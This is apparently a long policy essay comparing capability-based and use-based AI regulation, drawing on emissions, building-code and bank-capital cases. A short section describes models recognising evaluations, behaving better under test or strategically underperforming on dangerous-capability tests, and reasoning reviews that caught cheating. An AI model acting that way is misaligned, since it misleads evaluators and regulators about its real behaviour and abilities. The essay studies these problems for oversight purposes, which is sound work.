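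Existing measurements also cover some capabilities better than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can easily train models on such tasks, so faster progress there may not extend to other work. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools. Tasks that a computer can check are also the easiest to turn into a legal test, so a capability rule could define hacking ability precisely but be crude about other skills, such as guiding someone through laboratory work, where checking one answer may take weeks.

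### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model can behave differently when it recognises an evaluation even if its developer never intended it to, whereas carmakers had to program their diesel engines to run cleanly only under test.

This can distort results in two ways. In a test of propensity, the model may behave better than it would with a real customer. In a test of capability, it may perform below its ability, perhaps because training has in effect rewarded low scores on dangerous tasks. More attempts don't solve the second problem, because the 95 per cent confidence in the earlier calculation accounts only for chance. If a model holds back every time, 10,000 failures reveal no more about its ability than 100 do.

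Evaluators therefore need other evidence. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning, the intermediate text it writes before answering. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. It also caught many cases of cheating that might otherwise have been counted as real successes. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that its measurements were not misleading.

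Both methods depend on two things a test score can't guarantee: that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and that the developer answers the checklist honestly. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. A law that relies on capability tests should therefore also give evaluators the right to see the model's reasoning and ask how the developer trained it. These requirements govern the developer's conduct, so even a strict capability-based rule needs a process-based part.

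### Pretraining loss as a limit

Pretraining loss avoids several of these problems as a measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, November 2026). Developers would commit to "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. The limits would be voluntary, but a law could use the same measure.

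Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over the whole text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

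A developer can calculate a model's loss without designing tasks or finding ways to elicit its best performance. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

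OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, a drop that used to take a year takes less than two months. A capability limit that models seemed several years from reaching in 2025 could have taken effect within months.

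Replying for Anthropic in December, Kaplan welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them, loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by altering how they train or format the evaluation, and a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The OpenAI models that Anthropic uses as examples clearly show the first drawback.

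| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. For comparison, about 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch AI's similar scale. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have stopped very little of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

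In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its release date and the perplexity of its base model, the version before post-training. At constant perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 to 75 per cent).

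Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models. If it does, a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. It could well slow progress less than that, because developers would move staff and computing power into the kinds of training the limit didn't cover.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A very capable model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit. An auditor would catch that, but it is less clear what to do about a developer that changes how its model splits text into tokens, or trains it to predict several tokens at once, because both might be ordinary research. Regulators would need their own test data and auditors able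 to read training code.

Larsen and colleagues also worry that developers could keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then use them all at once when someone lifted or broke it. Other companies might steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss if a reasonable third party oversees it, because they want AI development to slow down in general and think later versions of the limit could close the gaps.

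Their conclusion makes sense given that goal, but it is a much weaker case for using loss to control a specific danger, because loss doesn't show whether a model has become better at designing pathogens or at writing contracts. Pachocki also concedes that one weakness of the measure is its distance from evaluations that developers can act on. A fall in loss would be more useful as a reason to run dangerous-capability tests early than as a limit itself.

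Anthropic prefers to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research together. The last of these may be the most important and is very hard to turn into a score. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A legal limit on this capability would have to rely on expert judgement, and outsiders could check little of it.

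### One score for defence and attack

Even with a perfect capability test, a regulator can't know who will use the ability. A model with a given score can improve either defence or attack, and a limit based on the score alone forbids both. The results of Project Glasswing suggest that giving up the defensive use would be a real loss.

Legislators can reduce the loss by applying the limit to access. The developer of a model above the threshold would be allowed to supply it only to users who have proved their identity and have a legitimate need, and would have to monitor their use. Repeated attempts would then favour defenders. If a model finds a particular flaw in 3 per cent of attempts, a defender who makes 100 attempts will find it about 95 per cent of the time, and can use the head start to repair it. OpenAI's Daybreak, a consortium for its cybersecurity model, is similar to Glasswing.

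This approach works best when defenders can act quickly. It helps less if hospitals take a year to install a fix, or if the volunteers who maintain an important piece of free software are overlooked. Vetting favours large, well-known organisations, and criminals can steal an approved user's account. The approach also requires the developer to keep the weights private. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints.

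Graded access is still much better than a single limit for everyone when an ability has large defensive uses. It makes the rule a hybrid, because the model's capability determines when the rule applies and the model's users determine what it requires. Companies had been choosing who gets access, but in 2026 the US government began to take over that decision.

### How the US government held back models in 2026

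The most forceful intervention came in June, when the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and the company disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The Department of Commerce gave permission to reactivate them around the start of July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

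Export control is an odd legal basis for this. Congress wrote the main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to govern goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreign nationals, not to license products sold at home. Yet American customers lost access to the models too.

The stated criteria also concerned how the company managed a risk, rather than what its models could do. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which the official said had damaged the government's trust. That explanation gives other developers no score to stay below and no way to find out in advance whether their own models would be restricted too.

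In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026), CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration had started deciding which companies could use the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since a request can be effective without legal force when the government has just forced a competitor's best models offline.

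The more general basis is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of 13 October, the administration had not published the framework behind it, so it was unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would instead make approval before release a statutory requirement.

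A separate accord from late September adds commitments about management, with six AI companies agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the standards are voluntary and include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

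The administration has shown that a government can restrict a frontier model within days, far faster than a legislature could amend a threshold. Some secrecy is defensible, because developers could train for a published test and attackers might learn something from it. But when the criteria are secret too, developers cannot plan, courts have little to review, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats similar models alike. Examination boards handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and grading rules but keeping the questions secret until the day of the exam. A regulator could likewise publish the capabilities it tests for, the thresholds and the consequences of crossing them, and keep only the test tasks secret.

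## What performance-based regulation achieved in other industries

A limit on what an AI model can do is a form of performance-based regulation, which governments have applied to cars, buildings and banks for decades. These rules worked well where regulators could measure the result directly, and badly where they relied on tests or estimates that predicted later results poorly.

### The promise and the evidence for it

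*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin et al., 2019) sets out the usual case for performance-based rules. A carmaker that must keep its exhaust emissions below a limit can change the fuel mixture, build a lighter car or fit a device that cleans the exhaust, and will presumably choose whichever costs least. A rule requiring a particular catalytic converter would impose the same solution on every carmaker and give none of them a reason to look for a better one. It would also guarantee sales for the converter's manufacturer. President Clinton told US agencies in 1993 to specify performance objectives where they could, and the next three administrations kept the instruction.

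Montgomery and colleagues, following earlier work by Hemenway, divide a performance standard into a requirement, a criterion and a test. For an AI model, these correspond to the danger the law names, the score it sets as a limit and the capability evaluation. One member of the group often heard at the Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard would be "Be safe", but nobody could check compliance with it. Precise criteria are easier to check but leave firms less freedom. A performance standard can also come close to prescribing a technology, as an American court observed when it said that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights.

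There is surprisingly little evidence that performance-based regulation delivers its promised benefits. May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, reviewed the literature and concluded that firms can fairly reliably expect more flexibility and perhaps lower costs, while most other effects depend on how a government designs and runs the system. Checking results may cost the government more than checking equipment, and none of the studies May reviewed looked at costs to the public. More than a decade later, *The Law of the Test* (Coglianese and Nash, 2017) still described how these standards perform in practice as virtually unstudied. Researchers also study scandals more than quiet compliance, so the best-documented cases are a better guide to how performance-based rules fail than to how often they fail.

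### Cleaner cars

Exhaust limits for American cars have been a measurable success. According to Morriss in *The Next Generation of Mobile Source Regulation*, new vehicles in the early 1980s emitted 96 per cent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than in 1970, and 76 per cent less nitrogen oxides.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how much of the fall would have happened without the limits. But it is hard to see why carmakers would have removed nearly all of a gas their customers couldn't see or smell unless a law required it. Carbon monoxide was also unusually well suited to a performance limit. An instrument at the tailpipe can measure it within minutes, and the gas itself does the harm, so a regulator doesn't have to infer the danger from something else.

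### Diesel engines in the laboratory and on the road

The same kind of rule failed twice for diesel engines. In the 1990s, heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) explains. The test simulated stop-and-go city driving, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, but long-distance trucks do much of their work at steady highway speeds. The manufacturers programmed the engines' computers to run cleanly under test conditions and to switch, after an extended time on the open road, to a setting that saved fuel but emitted more nitrogen oxides.

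The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Detroit Diesel Corporation Diesel Engine Settlement* states that seven companies sold 1.3 million of these engines, which emitted up to three times the permitted level. An engine that emitted the permitted amount in town and three times that amount on the highway would average 2.6 times the limit in a truck that did four-fifths of its work on highways, even though it passed the test. *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, by Coglianese and Nash, puts the excess emissions at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides and reports that they may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths.

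In 1998 the companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, including $83.4 million in penalties. Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reported that they denied polluting illegally and said the agency had known. If the agency did know, it tolerated a gap in its own test rather than being deceived, but the pollution was the same in either case.

Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were connected to laboratory equipment and kept emissions within the limit until the test was over. On the road they emitted around 40 times the limit. This went on for nearly seven years, and regulators found out only because a small non-profit group paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road, according to The Regulatory Review.

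The cases call for different remedies. The truck makers exploited a gap in what the test covered, so adding long stretches at highway speed would have exposed them. Volkswagen's software recognised the test itself, so a longer or more varied laboratory test would probably have made little difference, and someone had to measure the cars in ordinary use.

A test can also be unrepresentative when nobody is trying to get around it. Early American airbag standards used crash-test dummies the size of an average adult man. Manufacturers designed airbags that protected average men but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required dummies of several sizes.

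In June 2005, seven years after the settlement, the EPA published a rule that added tests of truck engines in use, under real driving conditions. This was a few years before Volkswagen began cheating in much the same way with cars. Cooke (2026), in *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, credits the rules that followed the truck scandal with large cuts in soot and nitrogen oxides. But *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025) found that the EPA had underestimated emissions by 0.12 million tons, after replacing the agency's assumptions about truck sales, scrappage and use with what had happened by 2022.

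### Leaky buildings in New Zealand

New Zealand's performance-based building code failed. Until the early 1990s, the country's rules prescribed how to build. A 1986 review found the system inefficient and expensive, and the Building Act 1991 replaced it with a code that stated the results a building had to achieve. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the code, which came into force on 1 January 1993, was meant to help the economy by making construction more innovative and efficient.

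Builders did innovate, putting up houses and apartment blocks with flat cladding panels and synthetic stucco, which were cheaper than traditional walls. Many used untreated timber frames behind claddings that other countries had accredited but that performed poorly in New Zealand's rain, according to the NZ Herald. Water got in and the frames rotted.

May traces the failure largely to the way buildings were approved. Developers could seek approval from the local council or from a private certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept. The Act did not require inspections during construction, so an official had to judge from the plans whether a new kind of wall would keep out water for decades, with little guidance from the national authority. Neither councils nor certifiers were able to make that judgment. May also describes a race to the bottom in approval standards, because councils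 that wanted development were reluctant to be strict and developers could choose where to build and whom to ask for approval.

Symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, but the problem became a national crisis only in 2002, nine years after the code took effect. Early reports suggested that it affected up to 18,000 homes, but later estimates were far higher. *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* puts the cost of repairs at NZ$11.3 billion to NZ$33 billion, or 6 to 18 per cent of the country's annual economic output. The top figure is based on 110,000 dwellings at NZ$300,000 each. These figures don't subtract what builders and buyers saved on cheaper construction, or the cost of leaks that would have happened under the old rules, so they don't show whether the reform was a net loss.

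The New Zealand Building Code required a result that nobody could observe when a building got its certificate. By the time anyone could observe it, builders had used similar designs on thousands of other sites. Some in the industry defend the code. "Not one leaky building complied with the New Zealand Building Code", according to Building Today, because the real code was its statement of the required performance, which a leaking wall plainly did not meet. One of the official inquiries, however, found that the code lacked detail on keeping out moisture. Even if the defence is correct, it does little to address the delay in detecting leaks.

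Faster reporting might have limited the damage. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation* blames weak feedback from the local authorities that ran the system and a failure to distinguish risks that people could assess from uncertainty about how the new approach would turn out. Both official inquiries nevertheless supported keeping performance-based regulation. The 2004 replacement regime was still performance-based but more conservative, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

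### German banks that estimated their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with their owners' money, called capital, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors or taxpayers. Under the older method, which small German banks kept, a bank needed €8 of capital for an unsecured €100 loan to a company, almost regardless of how sound the company was. Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in 2007, let banks instead use their own statistical models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A formula then converted the estimate into a capital requirement. For a borrower with the median estimate, 0.38 per cent, a €100 loan required about €5.20 of capital.

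This is only partly a performance standard, but it depends on measurement as a pure one does, and the banks did the measuring. Supervisors would approve a model only after the bank had used it internally for at least three years, and the bank then had to check it against actual defaults every year.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested how accurately banks' risk models estimated default risk. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in their data adopted the new method, but those banks made about half the loans. Supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time over several years, so during that period each bank was estimating default risk both for loans where the estimate determined its capital and for loans where it did not yet do so.

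| Average for the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not yet determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate the banks predicted | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

For loans where banks' default estimates determined their capital requirements, defaults exceeded the predictions in every year, through a downturn and a recovery. For other loans, the predictions were close in the first year and slightly too high after that. The two groups of borrowers might have differed, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. These were 22 to 29 per cent lower when a bank's capital requirement depended on them.

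The errors were largest where they reduced required capital the most. Under the formula, lowering a default estimate by a given amount reduces required capital more when the estimate is already low. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk, banks predicted that 0.06 per cent would default, and 0.53 per cent did. Banks needed €1.90 of capital per €100 of unsecured lending in this group, but the actual default rate implied €6.10. Across all the loans under the new method, Behn and colleagues calculate a shortfall of €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent of the capital the rules then required for the unsecured part. Banks that were short of capital also reported lower risk for the same borrower than banks with plenty.

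Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and none of this requires it. The banks did not lower their estimates for existing loans, which supervisors would have noticed. The problem was worst in new loans, where staff could leave out unfavourable impressions of a company that no rule obliged them to record. Competition could also have contributed more innocently, because when several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model is too optimistic will tend to win the business. But the banks charged higher interest rates on the loans they reported as safer, so they probably knew better, which counts against competition as a full explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

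The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at telling which borrowers would default, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. A supervisor who checked only how well the models ranked borrowers would have missed this error, which matters because capital requirements, like any legal threshold, depend on the level.

Supervisors had hundreds of models to examine, usually one at a time, and could not see the interest rates. Regulators have since agreed on Basel III, which sets a minimum for the estimates and limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital below the standard requirement. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors' own models would have solved the problem, because banks would have adjusted their lending to those too. They also leave open whether the earlier reform did more harm than good. The banks that adopted it increased lending by about 9 per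 cent relative to the others, which may have helped some borrowers.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Capability tests have the same weakness as the emissions tests Volkswagen cheated, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The remedy for cars was to measure them on the road, and a regulator could similarly sample what a model does for real customers. This would catch a model that passes its tests but behaves badly with customers, but it would be much less useful for finding a dangerous capability. Volkswagen's cars polluted whenever people drove them, so testing two was enough to reveal the problem. A model that could help someone make a weapon might go for months without anyone seriously trying to use it that way, and its ordinary conversations would look harmless.

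The truck engines show that tests can miss important behaviour even if a model never recognises that it is being tested. The engines' emissions rose after long running at steady speed, which the laboratory test did not include. Similarly, an AI agent that works for several days may run into situations that an hour-long evaluation never creates. Longer evaluations would help, but they cost more, and developers waiting to release a model will be reluctant to spend the extra time.

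The comparison with leaky buildings is weaker. A wall has to stand through years of rain before anyone knows whether it leaks, but evaluators can run a model thousands of times in a week, reset it after each attempt and retest it when someone invents a better test. If they find a fault in a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict the model the same day.

Although the test is easy to repeat, repeating it adds nothing if it omits the ability that matters, and the resulting harm could still take years to appear. Open-weight models are closer to the New Zealand case because nobody can repair the published copies. They are worse in one respect, because the copies are harder to locate than houses.

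The banks are the closest match to AI developers. A developer that tests its own model and wants a score below a legal limit can put a little less effort into elicitation, for instance by allowing fewer attempts, without falsifying anything. That would be easy to defend, much like a loan officer's decision to leave out a bad impression. A regulator would also have less to check the scores against, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the roughly 6,000 defaults in the German data, which could be compared with the banks' predictions. However, an outsider with access to the model can repeat the developer's test, with better tools if necessary, while a loan can't be repeated.

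The German study also suggests two fairly easy ways to look for bias. The banks' estimates were reasonable when nothing depended on them, so a regulator could collect capability scores for a year before a limit took effect and check whether the scores stopped rising afterward. It could also compare a low reported hacking score with what the company tells customers about the same model's ability to find software flaws, much as Behn and colleagues compared default estimates with interest rates.

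A capability rule could also borrow a floor from Basel III. The regulator would presume that a model with a given level of general ability has a corresponding level of dangerous ability unless the developer shows otherwise. This would be hard on a developer that had deliberately kept dangerous material out of its training data, but that developer would also have the records to prove it had done so.

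## Regulating what people do with AI

Use-based rules apply to an activity itself, such as rejecting a job applicant or making a fake nude photograph, so regulators don't have to predict harm from a capability test score. But legislators have to decide which activities to regulate, and many of the people who carry them out know little about the model they are using or don't intend to obey the law.

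### Bans, high-risk duties and ordinary law

The phrase "use-based" covers three kinds of law. Some laws ban a particular use. Others allow a use but attach extra duties to it, usually in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine, where a bad decision can do lasting damage. The third kind is ordinary law on harmful conduct, which can cover AI use without mentioning AI. Fraud, for example, is a crime even if the offender has a model write the letters.

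American opponents of regulating models usually want to rely on ordinary law. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law holds people responsible for hurting someone with a hammer, but lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime for making hammers. The US Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews takes this approach. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that the agency is not pursuing the developers of the models that write the reviews. A model can hardly distinguish a real customer who wants help with wording from a spammer.

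The hammer comparison suits open-weight models better than models that run on the developer's own servers, because a company that hosts a model receives every request, while a hammer maker can't see how a hammer is used after selling it. Relying on ordinary law also needn't free developers of responsibility. Manufacturers can be sued in some cases, such as when the head flies off a badly made hammer and injures someone.

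Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to regulating AI with laws written for other purposes and industries. They compare the result to the hasty patches that programmers accept to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. The export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 are a good example of what they object to. Their objection is weaker for fraud law, which fits AI-assisted fraud quite well.

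### From classification to enforcement

The EU's AI Act is the most elaborate law that attaches duties to high-risk uses. Suppose a software company uses a frontier developer's general-purpose model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, then sells the tool to a supermarket chain.

The company first has to classify the tool. The Act's high-risk fields include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A tool in one of these fields may fall outside the high-risk category if it does only a narrow preparatory task, such as putting CVs into a common format, but one that profiles applicants is always high-risk.

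The Act then divides the duties. The software company is the "provider". Its main obligations, as listed by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, are risk and quality management systems, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy, and an assessment of whether the product conforms to the rules. The supermarket is the "deployer" and must follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool, and keep the logs. The frontier developer has separate duties as the supplier of a general-purpose model. These duties depend partly on training compute and apply whether or not anyone uses the model for hiring.

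If the supermarket instead asks an ordinary chatbot to rank the applicants, it may turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. The Act would then treat the supermarket as the provider, so a single request from a manager could give the supermarket a software company's obligations.

Most of the documentation stays with the companies until an inspector asks for it or a rejected applicant complains. The inspector can then use the logs to look for signs of discrimination. Suppose the tool has assessed 5,000 men and 5,000 women and shortlisted 600 of the men and 400 of the women. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large if the underlying shortlisting rate were the same for both groups. The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the applicants may have differed in experience, but it helps the inspector decide what to investigate.

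*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) separates rules that punish harm after it occurs from rules that require procedures to prevent it. Ball thinks punishing harm is a sound basis for governing any technology, but finds that preventive rules often add paperwork to existing duties without establishing what responsible use looks like. Ball would prefer regulators to set quantitative standards for the industries they oversee. Such standards would suit hiring or lending, where companies make thousands of similar decisions, but they would be hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant that does something different for every customer.

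### The EU's delay and its new ban

The EU amended its AI Act to postpone most duties for high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems.

| Type of use | Examples | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|---|
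| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | Medical devices, machinery, vehicle safety parts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Newly banned uses | Sexual images of real people without their consent, child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The stand-alone systems gained 16 months. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about 22-fold over that period. The classification should still stay useful longer than a compute threshold, because deciding who gets a loan is the same activity whichever model does it. The detailed methods for testing such a system will probably become outdated much sooner.

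The amendment also added the ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits selling, putting into service or using an AI system for this purpose. Consent must be explicit and specific to the image. The maximum fine is the higher of €35 million and 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, it is the lower of the two.

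This use-based ban also affects how companies design their systems. Providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design and abuse detection, before they can put a system on the EU market (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The law therefore targets a harmful use but makes the company that supplies the tool responsible for much of the work of preventing it.

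*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be gone. The German think tank that did the analysis for Green members of the European Parliament found that the sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

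One afternoon is too short to judge a ban. But even a large fine will do little to an operator with no known address and no assets in Europe. The European Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. That approach may be more effective, because those companies run app stores, search engines and advertising systems, and could cut the sites off from many visitors without anyone finding the operators.

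### Texas and Colorado

Texas's HB 1709 shows how duties meant for high-risk uses of AI can extend to harmless activities. The bill defined "decision" broadly enough to include smaller choices made on the way to the final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that posting a job advertisement on social media might therefore have required an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees it. They think an employer might also have needed one for using a language model to help draft the job description.

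Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a sensible judge might have rejected these readings, but an employer would have had to rely on the judge doing so. Their example of a small business is slightly flawed because the bill exempted business users that counted as small under federal rules. A larger employer would still have faced the problem, and would have had to answer technical questions about its AI systems that they think even expert researchers might struggle with.

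They also expect a less visible drawback: if every new use needs a legal assessment, senior managers will control how the company uses AI, and staff will have less freedom to experiment. Drawing on Jeffrey Ding's work, they argue that the economic benefits of a general-purpose technology come largely from such decentralised experimentation. That undermines the common argument that use-based rules protect innovation. HB 1709 would have shifted some of the burden from developers to a much larger number of customers.

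Texas dropped the bill and in 2025 enacted a narrower law, HB 149, which mainly prohibits certain intentional abuses. Colorado's SB 205, signed on 17 May 2024, was closer to the original Texas bill, and Ball cites it as an example of pre-emptive regulation of uses. As signed, the law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to assess the systems' impact, tell people about their use in important decisions and let them appeal unfavourable results.

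Colorado's legislature later postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for changes. The 2024 text is therefore a better guide to how such a law can work than to what Colorado businesses must do today. The EU and Colorado both delayed their main duties before they took effect, so there is hardly any evidence of whether those duties reduce discrimination or what they cost.

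These laws fit AI systems built for a specific task much better than generative and general-purpose ones. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system, for example, knows from the start what it will do. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) separates the two kinds and recommends regulating the whole chain of events that leads to harm in a particular use. HB 1709 covered both, which largely explains why its scope was so hard to contain. State legislatures are less interested in controlling models than the public debate suggests. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* reviewed state AI bills and found that most legislative activity on AI does not regulate how systems are built.

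### Why the same output can be harmless or harmful

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best argument for regulating uses. Its example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email had no access to. The model could be sure of refusing every phishing email only if it refused to write any emails at all.

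Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology and disinformation. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions that ordinary biologists also ask. A propagandist could have a model summarise true news stories accurately, then add the misleading context separately. They cite research that found true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A model could therefore be very useful to a propagandist without ever writing a false sentence.

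Nudification is an especially clear case because the EU's ban depends on consent, which a model cannot determine from a photograph. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed these images as an exception to their argument, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out the issue of consent. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because legitimate users would lose much less than if a model refused to write emails. They do make an exception to their argument for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used.

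Their argument is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. It also weakens when a single AI agent carries out more of the attack. An agent that researches the victim, writes the email, takes over the account and copies the files has nearly all the context that a model writing only the email lacks. Criminals can hide their purpose by dividing the work among several accounts or models, although this takes more effort and gives the companies more chances to notice.

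Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Reviewing an account after hundreds of requests is much easier than judging each request alone, and after an attack the host can sometimes tell what the earlier requests were for.

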